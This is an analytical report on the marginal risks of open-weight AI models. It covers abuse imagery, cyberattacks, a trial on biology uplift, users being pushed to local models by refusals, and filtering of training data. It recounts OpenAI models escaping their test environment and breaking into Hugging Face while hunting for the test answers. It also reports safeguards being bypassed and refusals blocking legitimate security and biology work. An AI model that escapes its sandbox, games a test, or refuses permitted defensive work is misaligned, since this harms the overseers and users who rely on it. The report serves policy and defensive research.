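The case for a large marginal risk is strongest for sexual imagery. Photoshop required skill and time for each picture. With an open-weight image model, one skilled person can fine-tune a version that depicts a particular woman, and then anyone with a copy can make as many pictures of her as they like. Kapoor and colleagues describe harm to real victims and note that abusers can also use such images for extortion.

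The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to have it removed, studied one dark-web forum in 2023 and found that users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images there in a single month. IWF analysts assessed 11,108 of the images and judged that 2,978 broke British law. The IWF reported that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then produce unlimited images offline, with no opportunity for detection.

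The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) identified 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. In July 2025 it said that offenders appeared to have made the most realistic videos by fine-tuning a freely available model on real abuse videos, sometimes only a handful. The yearly totals include videos made with any AI model, so they don't show how many were made with open-weight models.

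Closed models can cause the same harm when their hosts screen poorly for misuse. In January 2026 the IWF found sexual images of girls that appeared to come from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI can fix Grok's filters, but nobody can do the same for an image model on an offender's laptop.

Police can still act against what offenders distribute, and platforms can remove known images. Kapoor and colleagues think a crackdown on models specially tuned to make sexual images is feasible and warranted. They are less hopeful about restricting the general image models these are built on, which are already on too many machines. AI-generated images of children also burden investigators, who may have to work out whether a picture shows a real child in need of rescue.

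### The rise in cyberattacks

Attackers were interested in open-weight models well before the autumn. In June 2026 a security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it was to get GLM-5.2 past its refusals (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). Lawfare, an American publication on national security, has argued that open-weight models are already extremely useful for parts of an attack, but neither this argument nor the forum discussions are evidence of a successful break-in.

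Better evidence came on 24 November 2026, when the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct an AI model through the stages of a break-in. Security professionals originally built them for authorised tests. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to these frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

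An illegal reseller sells access to a model that someone else hosts, often a closed one, without the host's permission. The host can still examine those exchanges, so attacks of this kind are a failure of screening rather than a result of open weights. The NCSC didn't say how many attacks involved resellers and how many involved open-weight models, so open-weight models could account for most of the rise or for a small part of it.

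According to the NCSC, the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and the hacking tools that the AI agents used gave a typical attacker no new capability. But the frameworks are faster, cheaper and more thorough than a person, and they learn from failure more quickly. An attacker can now take minutes to find a forgotten password or an unprotected API that might once have gone unnoticed for years. The marginal risk here is many more attacks of a familiar kind. The NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, and for now defenders can easily detect the frameworks because their network activity is conspicuous.

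*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold for further activity inside a network. Attackers reportedly used Artex, currently the most prominent framework, to compromise the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. An attacker's use of Artex doesn't show whether the model behind it was open or closed.

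Open-weight models may have contributed to the rise that the NCSC describes, but the timing fits only loosely. On 14 August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The rise began in September, but the frameworks were also spreading then and closed models were improving.

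It is also uncertain how much the total number of attacks has grown. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were finding far more flaws but that experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated its marked rise to September. Reports may have taken time to arrive, or some criminals who used to attack by hand may have switched to AI. Such a switch would raise the number of AI-assisted attacks by more than the total number of attacks, and only growth in the total reflects added harm.

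### What $1,000 buys

Epoch tested whether GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could attack the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes security fixes in its code before the update reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used those fixes to produce working exploits for all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each exploit cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. A victim who opened the attacker's web page could lose files and passwords without clicking on anything.

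The low price excludes preparation. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including early trials and a realistic test environment. A criminal starting from nothing would therefore pay more than $1,000 for the first exploit, though probably not the full $100,000. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome cost about another $100,000, and all failed.

None of this harmed anyone. Epoch told Mozilla about a previously unknown flaw that the most recent exploits relied on, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October. Anthropic had already shown that its restricted Mythos model could exploit Windows in a similar way, but now anyone could use a model with that ability.

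Ament and colleagues didn't need to run GLM-5.3 locally. They used several providers, including Z.ai, and none refused or intervened. They had described the work as a security exercise, but otherwise did what a real attacker would do. A host could have seen all of it, so open weights don't fully explain the lack of control. The hosts either weren't looking for this kind of work or couldn't tell it from legitimate research.

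### Would an open-weight Mythos have been tolerable?

When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of such a model. Anthropic wrote that the fallout from the spread of such abilities "could be severe".

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in early autumn that these warnings had been wrong. GLM-5.3 had reached the same level of ability and its weights had been public for more than a month, yet he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos itself in April, the world would have been more or less fine. There would have been more incidents, but they would have looked like an acceleration of existing harms rather than a new kind of danger. He considered the warnings a falsifiable prediction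 and expected it to prove false.

A wave of disclosures then revealed critical flaws in widely used software, and some people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026) partly revised his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* on 30 October. He still largely stood by it, but he was nervous and admitted he was not a cybersecurity expert. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for a forced and expensive change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to people who had soberly predicted a period of instability.

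Lambert also argues that an exploit is only one step towards harm. In Epoch's Firefox example, the attacker still has to set up a web page and get people to visit it. Lambert thinks open models also help balance attack and defence, since defenders can use them too.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, predicted in April that Mythos would cause "chaos" in attackers' hands, and Lambert considers this one of the more reasonable warnings. By late October they agreed on much of what had happened. In *AI #192*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that there had been no major damage so far because security testers and other well-meaning hackers had carried out most of the important hacks. But he thinks this is "borrowed time", while Lambert expects people to muddle through and patch the most urgent problems.

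Anthropic remains more worried than Lambert. In September, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the abilities available to malicious actors, though they accept that defenders can benefit from the model too. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. This is evidence of what attackers could do rather than of harm they have done, and it comes from Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai.

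Events since GLM-5.3 came out in August can't show what would have happened if the weights of Mythos Preview had been public from its first day in April. By August, defenders had spent about four months using Mythos to find flaws. With public weights, attackers could have searched for the same flaws at the same time. The defenders' head start may have made little difference, especially if many of the flaws were still unpatched in August, but Lambert's comparison works only if it made almost none.

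His prediction about the kind of harm has been more accurate. The attacks in the NCSC's November notice were an acceleration, exploiting old weaknesses faster and more cheaply. Still, "fine" might not describe the outcome for a company that lost a week's business to one of them.

### Biology: a trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work comes from a randomised trial. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no experience of laboratory biology. They assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in how to use AI.

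The participants then spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. They worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to find their own instructions and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

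The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

AI seems to have helped more with the earlier stages. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did it about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions. Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group got that far. Pooling the results, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible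 range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

The models often gave wrong answers about DNA sequences and materials, and a beginner would struggle to notice these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells.

The trial can't rule out a substantial effect, because so few people in either group completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI doubled the odds of completing those tasks. A much larger trial would be needed to settle the question.

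The trial's relevance to a real attack is also limited. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, so a real attempt would be harder. On the other hand, they had only eight weeks and couldn't study outside the sessions. The trial also provides no evidence about trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions.

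The trial used closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. They are reasonable stand-ins for the open-weight models of that summer. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an August 2025 OpenAI test of practical laboratory knowledge in which the open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. But today's open-weight models are much stronger than any of these, and no published trial of this size has tested them on laboratory work.

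A second study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two results are compatible, because a model can supply a good written answer but the user still needs practical skill to keep cells alive. The laboratory trial is therefore better evidence about weapons, though it will become less reassuring as models improve and if laboratory robots take over more of the manual work.

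### Why harm from local use is hard to trace

Investigators can blame an open-weight model for an attack only if they establish that the attacker used AI, that the model was open-weight, and that the attack would otherwise have failed or never happened. They usually see only what the attacker did to the victim's systems. If the attacker ran the model locally, any record of the prompts is on the attacker's own machine.

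Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an unusual case in which the security company could prove that attackers had used AI, because they had left their development tools on a device Sophos could examine. Sophos says that AI assistance is invisible in the records of many incidents, so the true number of AI-assisted attacks is probably higher than any security company can demonstrate. This reasoning is sound, although Sophos sells protection against such attacks.

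The reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish don't fill the gap, because each company sees only the misuse of its own models. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a commentary by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that skilled attackers may use open models to avoid monitoring. Published cases could therefore make closed models look more dangerous than open ones simply because closed models are monitored.

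A lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no attacks have occurred. Suppose that 2% of attacks carried out with a local model leave evidence that identifies the model. If there had been 20 such attacks, the chance that none left this evidence would be 67%, and with 100 attacks it would still be 13%. Having no confirmed cases would therefore be strong evidence against 500 attacks, but very weak evidence against 20.

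People who fear open-weight models can't use the gap in records of attacks as evidence of hidden harm, because the records would look the same if no hidden attacks had happened. Even when attackers did use a local model, many might have carried out the attack without it.

Harm from open-weight models is easier to trace in some fields than in others. Abuse images are themselves evidence of the crime, and offenders share tuned models and discuss them on forums that analysts can read. A stolen password or copied database carries no sign of the model that helped to steal it. This may partly explain why the case against open-weight models looks strongest for imagery.

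If criminals had used open-weight models to shut down hundreds of hospitals or leave cities without power, the public would know about the damage even if investigators never identified the model. Lambert was therefore right to treat the lack of such damage by October as evidence against the most extreme predictions, although two months is a short time to test them. The lack of large-scale damage is much weaker evidence about smaller crimes, such as a theft from a company that never finds out how the thief got in.

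## Do restrictions on closed models push people to local ones?

Restrictions on closed models do push some people to local ones. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs one of the big download sites for open-weight models, was investigating a break-in when the hosted models it tried refused much of the work. It finished the investigation with an open-weight model on its own machines. But most of the measured growth in open-weight use seems to be due to price, and many of the new users send their requests to a hosting company instead of running a model locally. There is no good measurement of how many criminals switch to local models when a closed model refuses to help them.

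Displacement happens when users move from a restricted, monitored model to an unrestricted, unmonitored one. Honest users who move lose time or the use of a better model. A restriction can also increase the harm it was supposed to prevent if criminals move, because the host can no longer see or stop them.

### Four restrictions and whom they affect

Companies and governments restrict closed models in four main ways.

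| Restriction | Who is most affected | Where they might go |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, including rerouting to a weaker model | Misusers, and people whose honest work resembles misuse, such as security staff and biologists | An older closed model, another host or an open-weight model |
| Vetted-only access | Small firms and independent researchers without approval | The best model available to the public |
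| Data retention | Organisations with duties of confidentiality | A host that stores less, or their own servers |
| Government bans | Everyone in a country or of a nationality, whatever their purpose | Other countries' models or open-weight copies |

Refusals affect some honest people by design. Anthropic flags some probably harmless requests to leave what it calls a safety margin, which it made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that its writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the model's release and was downgraded to a weaker model. Anthropic fixed that example within days. According to Powered by AI's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, security industry veteran Matt Suiche complained that Fable treated a request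 for secure code as cybersecurity work.

Suiche suspected that the filters reacted to keywords. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study from before Fable's release, found that the models it tested reacted to meaning more than to single words, so rewording a request might not help. The models refused 43.8% of requests to harden a system against attack, 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, 22.7% of requests to assess vulnerabilities and 18.9% of requests to help respond to an incident. They refused no log-analysis requests, which seldom resemble an attack. If these rates are typical, defenders face refusals most often in some of the most important parts of their job.

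Limiting a new model to vetted users excludes nearly everyone at first, but the people excluded can keep using whatever they used before. Data retention is the most direct reason to use a local model, although the retention dispute of 2026 showed that a bank may also persuade its host to store less.

Government bans are the least selective kind of restriction. When the US government restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including users in the US. Older Claude models remained available.

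In many of these cases a host can still see what the user does. Jacob Krell, who works on AI security at Suzu Labs, told SC Media that he had "hit the same wall" as Hugging Face and still uses Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly block legitimate analysis of exploit code (*Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*). He forgoes two generations of progress, but Anthropic can still monitor his requests.

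### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack that an AI agent carried out from beginning to end. The agent used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in the site's dataset-processing system, which let it run its own code on one of the company's machines. It then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal groups of servers over a weekend.

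The company's own AI-based monitoring detected the attack. The team then wanted AI agents to read all of the more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct their order, list the credentials that the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys.

The team first tried leading models through commercial APIs. It had to send them large amounts of real attack commands, exploit code and traces of the attacker's command-and-control channel, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face said this happened because the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

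The team switched to GLM-5.2 and ran it on the company's own servers. Hugging Face says AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also meant that the team did not send the attacker's data or the stolen credentials outside the company's systems. A hosted model would not have offered this, even if it had answered every question.

Hugging Face concluded that, before an incident happens, defenders should choose and test a model they can run themselves. It also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and said it was sending its feedback to the companies concerned.

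Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that a longer account of 27 July named the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". They evidently did some of it. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian IT firm noze, explains that the team then used GLM-5.2 to help work out how the attacker had scrambled its messages. A simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the secrets that the team recovered once it could decode the messages. The refused work was therefore important, because it showed the company which credentials to replace.

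The attacker turned out to be a group of closed models. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. They had escaped from the test environment and were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test and was running them without its usual classifiers. Hugging Face was right that its attacker was free of restrictions its own team faced. But the case isn't evidence that attackers prefer open-weight models, because OpenAI had removed the restrictions itself.

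It is not clear how much the refusals hindered Hugging Face's response. *The safety penalty*, from the network company Cisco's security research group, Talos, says that the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed it. Hugging Face's disclosure mentions no delay and doesn't say how many requests the hosted models refused. Cisco Talos's claim that most organisations couldn't have made the same switch is more persuasive. Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, so it had the machines and expertise to change models during an attack. A hospital with the same problem would probably have gone back to reading the logs by hand.

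### What people concluded from it

Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, went further than his company's disclosure, writing on X that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. He adds in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) that a company under attack needs tools that won't flag its account or refuse to look at malicious code. The article notes that his business is built on open models and that he had opposed safety restrictions on them before.

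Others had similar trouble, which makes his account easier to believe. Besides Krell, a contributor to The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* wrote that his team had recently had its "own version" of the experience. *Open models, open harnesses, open security*, a letter in the same newsletter, mentions several security officers who were frustrated by refusals. These are anecdotes from people who favour open models, but a classifier with a deliberately wide safety margin very likely caused some trouble of this kind.

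David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, drew the broader lesson that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without difficulty. This argument is good only for tasks on which open-weight models have caught up, such as reading attack logs. That July they were still well behind on others, such as building the most serious Chrome exploits, and a company that dropped all its safeguards because of Sacks's argument would help attackers with those too.

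AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) quotes two outside experts. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, said that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers can still get capable models creates an "asymmetric disadvantage", which he expects to grow. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, said the safeguards create an opening for Chinese competitors but thought removing them was the wrong answer. He wants companies to decide who gets which abilities instead of refusing everyone alike.

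Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, considers a different restriction, an American ban on Chinese models. He accepts that such models could contain hidden flaws, but a ban in force that July would have left Hugging Face with only the models that were refusing to help. The company might have used an American open-weight model, an option Sherman doesn't discuss, though these were generally weaker. A ban would also do little against criminals, who can keep copies of a model even if doing so is illegal.

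### What the usage figures show

A single company's experience can't show how common displacement is. The best-known figures come from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which analysed more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through the platform OpenRouter, mostly between November 2024 and November 2025. Open-weight models' share of tokens rose to about a third by the end of the period. Chinese open-weight models made up as little as 1.2% in some weeks of late 2024 and almost 30% in some later weeks.

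Refusals are a plausible cause of the shift to open-weight models for roleplay, which here includes storytelling, games and adult content. Roleplay made up about 52% of open-weight use. Closed models' share of roleplay on the platform fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% in the last weeks of the study. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open-weight models attract roleplay users partly because content filters constrain them less. That fits the pattern in programming, where filters matter less and closed models kept most of the use. But roleplay also uses many tokens and rarely needs the best model, so price could produce the same pattern.

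The data can't separate these explanations. Aubakirova and colleagues did not see what users wrote. OpenRouter automatically categorized a sample of about 0.25% of prompts, drawn from users who had agreed to this in exchange for lower prices. The sample probably contains too many people who care about cost and too few who care about privacy.

The figures for 2026 point more clearly to price. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* reports that Chinese models handled more than 30% of OpenRouter's traffic every week from 8 February, compared with an average of 11% the year before. An OpenRouter employee said they were 60% to 90% cheaper than their rivals. The startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, and its chief executive said this saved millions. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Chinese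 open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter by July, and it also describes a shift towards cheaper models.

The timing also counts against refusals as the main cause. The Chinese models' share had passed 30% four months before Anthropic released Fable 5 with its unusually strict filters. Those filters may have added to the shift later, but they can't have started it.

Some headline figures overstate the shift. The 60% in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* is correct for that platform, but developers go to OpenRouter largely to compare models and prices. Counting tokens also favours cheap models, because a customer who pays a tenth of the price can buy ten times as many tokens for the same money.

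Spending data from the payments company Ramp covers a wider range of businesses. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports that the share of Ramp's AI-buying customers paying for a platform that serves open-weight models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. Ramp's economist saw no effect yet on spending with OpenAI or Anthropic. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points to 43.5% in July, when Fable 5 came back with an even more sensitive classifier. If refusals were driving many businesses away, that share should have fallen.

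However, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, so most businesses seldom encountered its filters. The Ramp data also can't show whether customers that still pay Anthropic send their refused requests elsewhere. Hugging Face, for example, could have kept paying for Claude throughout the attack, and no spending figure would have revealed the switch.

Some businesses leave closed models because they want a model they can change. The news and information company Thomson Reuters built a model on Alibaba's Qwen to review documents, a task it had previously given to Claude. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, built one on Kimi K3 and said it outperformed Fable 5 on complex legal tasks. Both companies wanted to train a model on their own kind of work, which looser filters on a closed model would not have let them do.

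### How many of them run a model locally?

A business that moves to an open-weight model usually still relies on a hosting company. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reports that some startups run Chinese models themselves, but many pay American hosting companies to keep their data in the United States. OpenRouter's figures cover only hosted use, which the hosting company could still monitor.

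Local use is much harder to count. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) found 32,723 machines running Ollama, a popular program for local models, that anyone on the internet could reach on 4 July 2026. The true number of local users must be much higher, because a properly configured home computer can't be reached from outside. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 12,360 collections of files on Hugging Face related to removing models' safeguards. About two thirds were compressed copies, which run on smaller machines. That is a large supply, but the count doesn't show how many people use the files or what they used before.

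*Open AI in the Wild* (2026) looked instead at what people say in posts on r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run models themselves. Members mentioned control, privacy and unrestricted use. Some objected to the "paternalistic" filters of closed models, and one compared a model limited for safety to a dull knife. Members cited cost both for and against running models locally. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home took $20 of electricity, against $400 from the cheapest host, while another thought it would take six years of running to pay for the hardware.

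These posts show that refusals motivate some people to use local models, but most of the forum's members had already chosen them, so the posts are weak evidence of how often refusals lead people to switch. A survey of people who had recently met a refusal would be more useful, particularly if it included those who just rephrased the question.

An experiment would be better still, but nobody seems to have published one that follows users after a refusal. A host could easily run one by giving a random half of its customers a slightly more sensitive classifier for a month, then comparing how many in each half cancelled or sent fewer requests. Anthropic could also check whether biologists who had stopped using Fable 5 came back after the company narrowed its biology classifiers in August. Neither comparison would show where people went, though a follow-up survey might.

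### Would criminals move too?

Whether malicious users move to local models matters most for safety, but the usage figures don't separate them from other users. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows which facts would settle the question.

Suppose 100 people want to misuse a closed model, and each would do one unit of harm if not stopped. The host's monitoring stops a share *d* of them. If *d* is 0.5, the host stops 50 people and the other 50 do 50 units of harm.

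Now the host adds a restriction that shuts all 100 out of the model. A share *s* of them switch to open-weight models and the rest give up. An open-weight model is *r* times as useful for their purpose as the closed one, so each person who switches does *r* units of harm. The total per person is *s* × *r*, where it used to be 1 − *d*. The restriction therefore reduces harm only if

*s* × *r* < 1 − *d*.

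If *r* is 0.6 and 60 of the 100 switch, they do 36 units of harm, which is less than 50. If 90 switch, they do 54 units, and the restriction has increased the harm. The table gives the largest share that can switch before this happens.

| Share the host would have stopped (*d*) | Usefulness of open-weight models (*r*) | The restriction helps if fewer than this share switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | It helps even if everyone switches |
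| 0.5 | 0.6 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 56% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 11% |

The better a host is at catching misusers, the more harm it does by driving them to local models. If open-weight models are nearly as good as closed ones and the host would have stopped 90% of misusers, a new restriction does more harm than good once 11% of them switch. A host that catches almost no misusers risks little by driving them away, so it may as well refuse their requests.

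In July Kimi K3 got about 60% as far through the British institute's simulated attack as the most capable American models, which suggests an *r* of about 0.6, although steps in a test aren't the same as harm. By December Kimi K3.1 Pro was doing about as well as Mythos 5 on newer tests, so *r* for the restriction on Mythos 5 has probably risen close to 1 in about half a year. A restriction may be well worth having when a closed model comes out, but once an open-weight model has matched it, the restriction may do more harm than good, provided that the host's monitoring works. Hosts therefore have a reason to loosen particular refusals as open-weight models catch up, while continuing to monitor.

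Much less is known about *d*, because nobody knows how many misusers the companies miss. It should also measure the share of harm prevented, which is smaller than the share of accounts that a host eventually closes, because some users, such as the Russian-speaking espionage group, do much of their damage before their accounts are closed.

As for *s*, Cisco Talos says, without giving a source, that state-sponsored groups "simply moved" to models on their own machines after closed models banned them. In published cases, misusers have found other ways to stay on closed models. The bird-flu researcher in Anthropic's report switched from the better Claude models to weaker ones, and the French-speaking activist used other people's accounts. But Anthropic can see only the people who stay, so these cases don't show that misusers usually stay.

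The model leaves out a good deal, and some of it matters.

The calculation uses averages, so it underestimates the harm if the people most likely to switch also get the most out of an open-weight model. Suppose 80 of the 100 are beginners, of whom 10% switch, with an *r* of 0.3. The other 20 are experts, of whom 90% switch, with an *r* of 0.9. On average, 26% switch and *r* is 0.42, which gives about 11 units of harm. Calculating the two groups separately gives 18.6 units, 16.2 of them from experts.

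It also assumes that nobody monitors open-weight models. Some people who switch will use a managed host, which could also catch them. If such hosts stopped half of everyone who switched, the harm after switching would halve. Half would be optimistic at present, since no host intervened in Epoch AI's Firefox research.

The model also omits the benefits of monitoring beyond catching a particular person. A host that investigates a fraudster can warn other companies, as Anthropic did in the dating-app case. If it drives the fraudster away instead, it learns nothing to pass on. But an investigation may take weeks, while a refusal takes effect before any harm is done.

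Finally, the formula includes only the harm criminals do and leaves out any losses to defenders. A restriction that slightly reduces that harm could still be a bad idea if it stops thousands of defenders from doing their work.

### Keeping defenders on monitored models

Vetted access is meant to reduce those losses. The host checks who an applicant is, then offers a model with fewer safeguards. The defender gets help with work that a public model would refuse, and the host can still monitor how the model is used. This is roughly what Kothari proposed. Vetted access also lets a company keep strict filters for the public without losing every customer in the security industry.

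The two main programmes are Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. Glasswing began in April with a limited number of companies, and by early June Anthropic had extended it to hundreds of organisations in 15 countries. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, found 75 flaws using Mythos and GPT-5.5, compared with the 5 to 10 it usually finds in a month, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Results like these give a company a strong reason to stay with a monitored model.

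Hugging Face is a counterexample, since it had no suitable access when it needed it. OpenAI brought the company into Trusted Access only after the attack, and announced this on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended. OpenAI now encourages other defenders to apply, but they would have to do so well before an attack. The one on Hugging Face lasted about four and a half days, and a small organisation may not discover that it needs special access until a hosted model refuses to read its logs.

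Even carefully vetted users of Mythos face strict safeguards, according to OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*. They can also lose access through no fault of their own. After the June export controls, the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June, but at the end of the month the company was still negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad.

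Approval also doesn't solve the problem of confidential data. The Hugging Face logs contained stolen credentials, some of which may still have worked when the team began to read the logs. Sending such credentials to a host creates a new risk during an attack, even if the host is honest and the model answers every question.

For some tasks a defender has little reason to apply at all. Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, tested 26 models on 50 tasks in which a model reads a report about an attack and writes a rule to detect it. The open-weight GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.74 out of 1 in a run that cost $2, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69 in a run that cost $50. Garg and colleagues regard the leading models as roughly equal, partly because another run of GLM-5.3-flash scored only 0.70. But a security team that writes many such rules could save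 a lot of money by using an open-weight model, even if the closed one never refuses.

The case for vetted access is stronger when closed models are clearly ahead of open-weight ones, as they were at finding unknown flaws when Glasswing began. A defender who turned to an open-weight model in April would have been using a much weaker model.

Many defenders may end up using both kinds. Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at SANS, a security training institute, advises companies to test an open-weight model before they need it, and a study he co-wrote about the incident recommends the same. Cisco Talos describes a way to automate the arrangement, in which software sends most requests to a hosted model and passes any that are refused to a model the company controls. The company keeps the better model for ordinary work and always gets an answer. The host sees the request it refused but nothing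 that happens afterwards, and a criminal could set up the same software.

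## Can misuse be limited once the weights are public?

Some measures limit misuse of a model even after its weights are public, but almost none of them show how people use it. People with the weights can remove the refusals the maker trained into the model. For more lasting protection, the maker can leave dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, or test what an attacker could do with the weights and withhold them if the results are bad. After release, the remaining control belongs to other companies that distribute copies, rent out machines, or run models for customers.

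In its 2025 overview, *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute rates two measures as especially important: choosing the training data carefully, and letting auditors modify a model instead of only questioning it. These ratings are the best guesses of the institute's own researchers, and the institute had just taken part in the main study of training data.

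### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training. Refusal training comes later and leaves that knowledge in place. If developers remove dangerous documents from the training data before pretraining, an attacker who gets past the refusals should find little dangerous knowledge in the model.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch. All had the same design, with 6.9 billion weights, and each was trained on 550 billion tokens. One used the full data and others used filtered data.

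The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for technical terms that an AI model had collected from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and were kept. A small classifier could then examine the flagged documents and restore any that were ordinary biology. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

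O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models a standard multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and they showed no measurable loss in other subjects.

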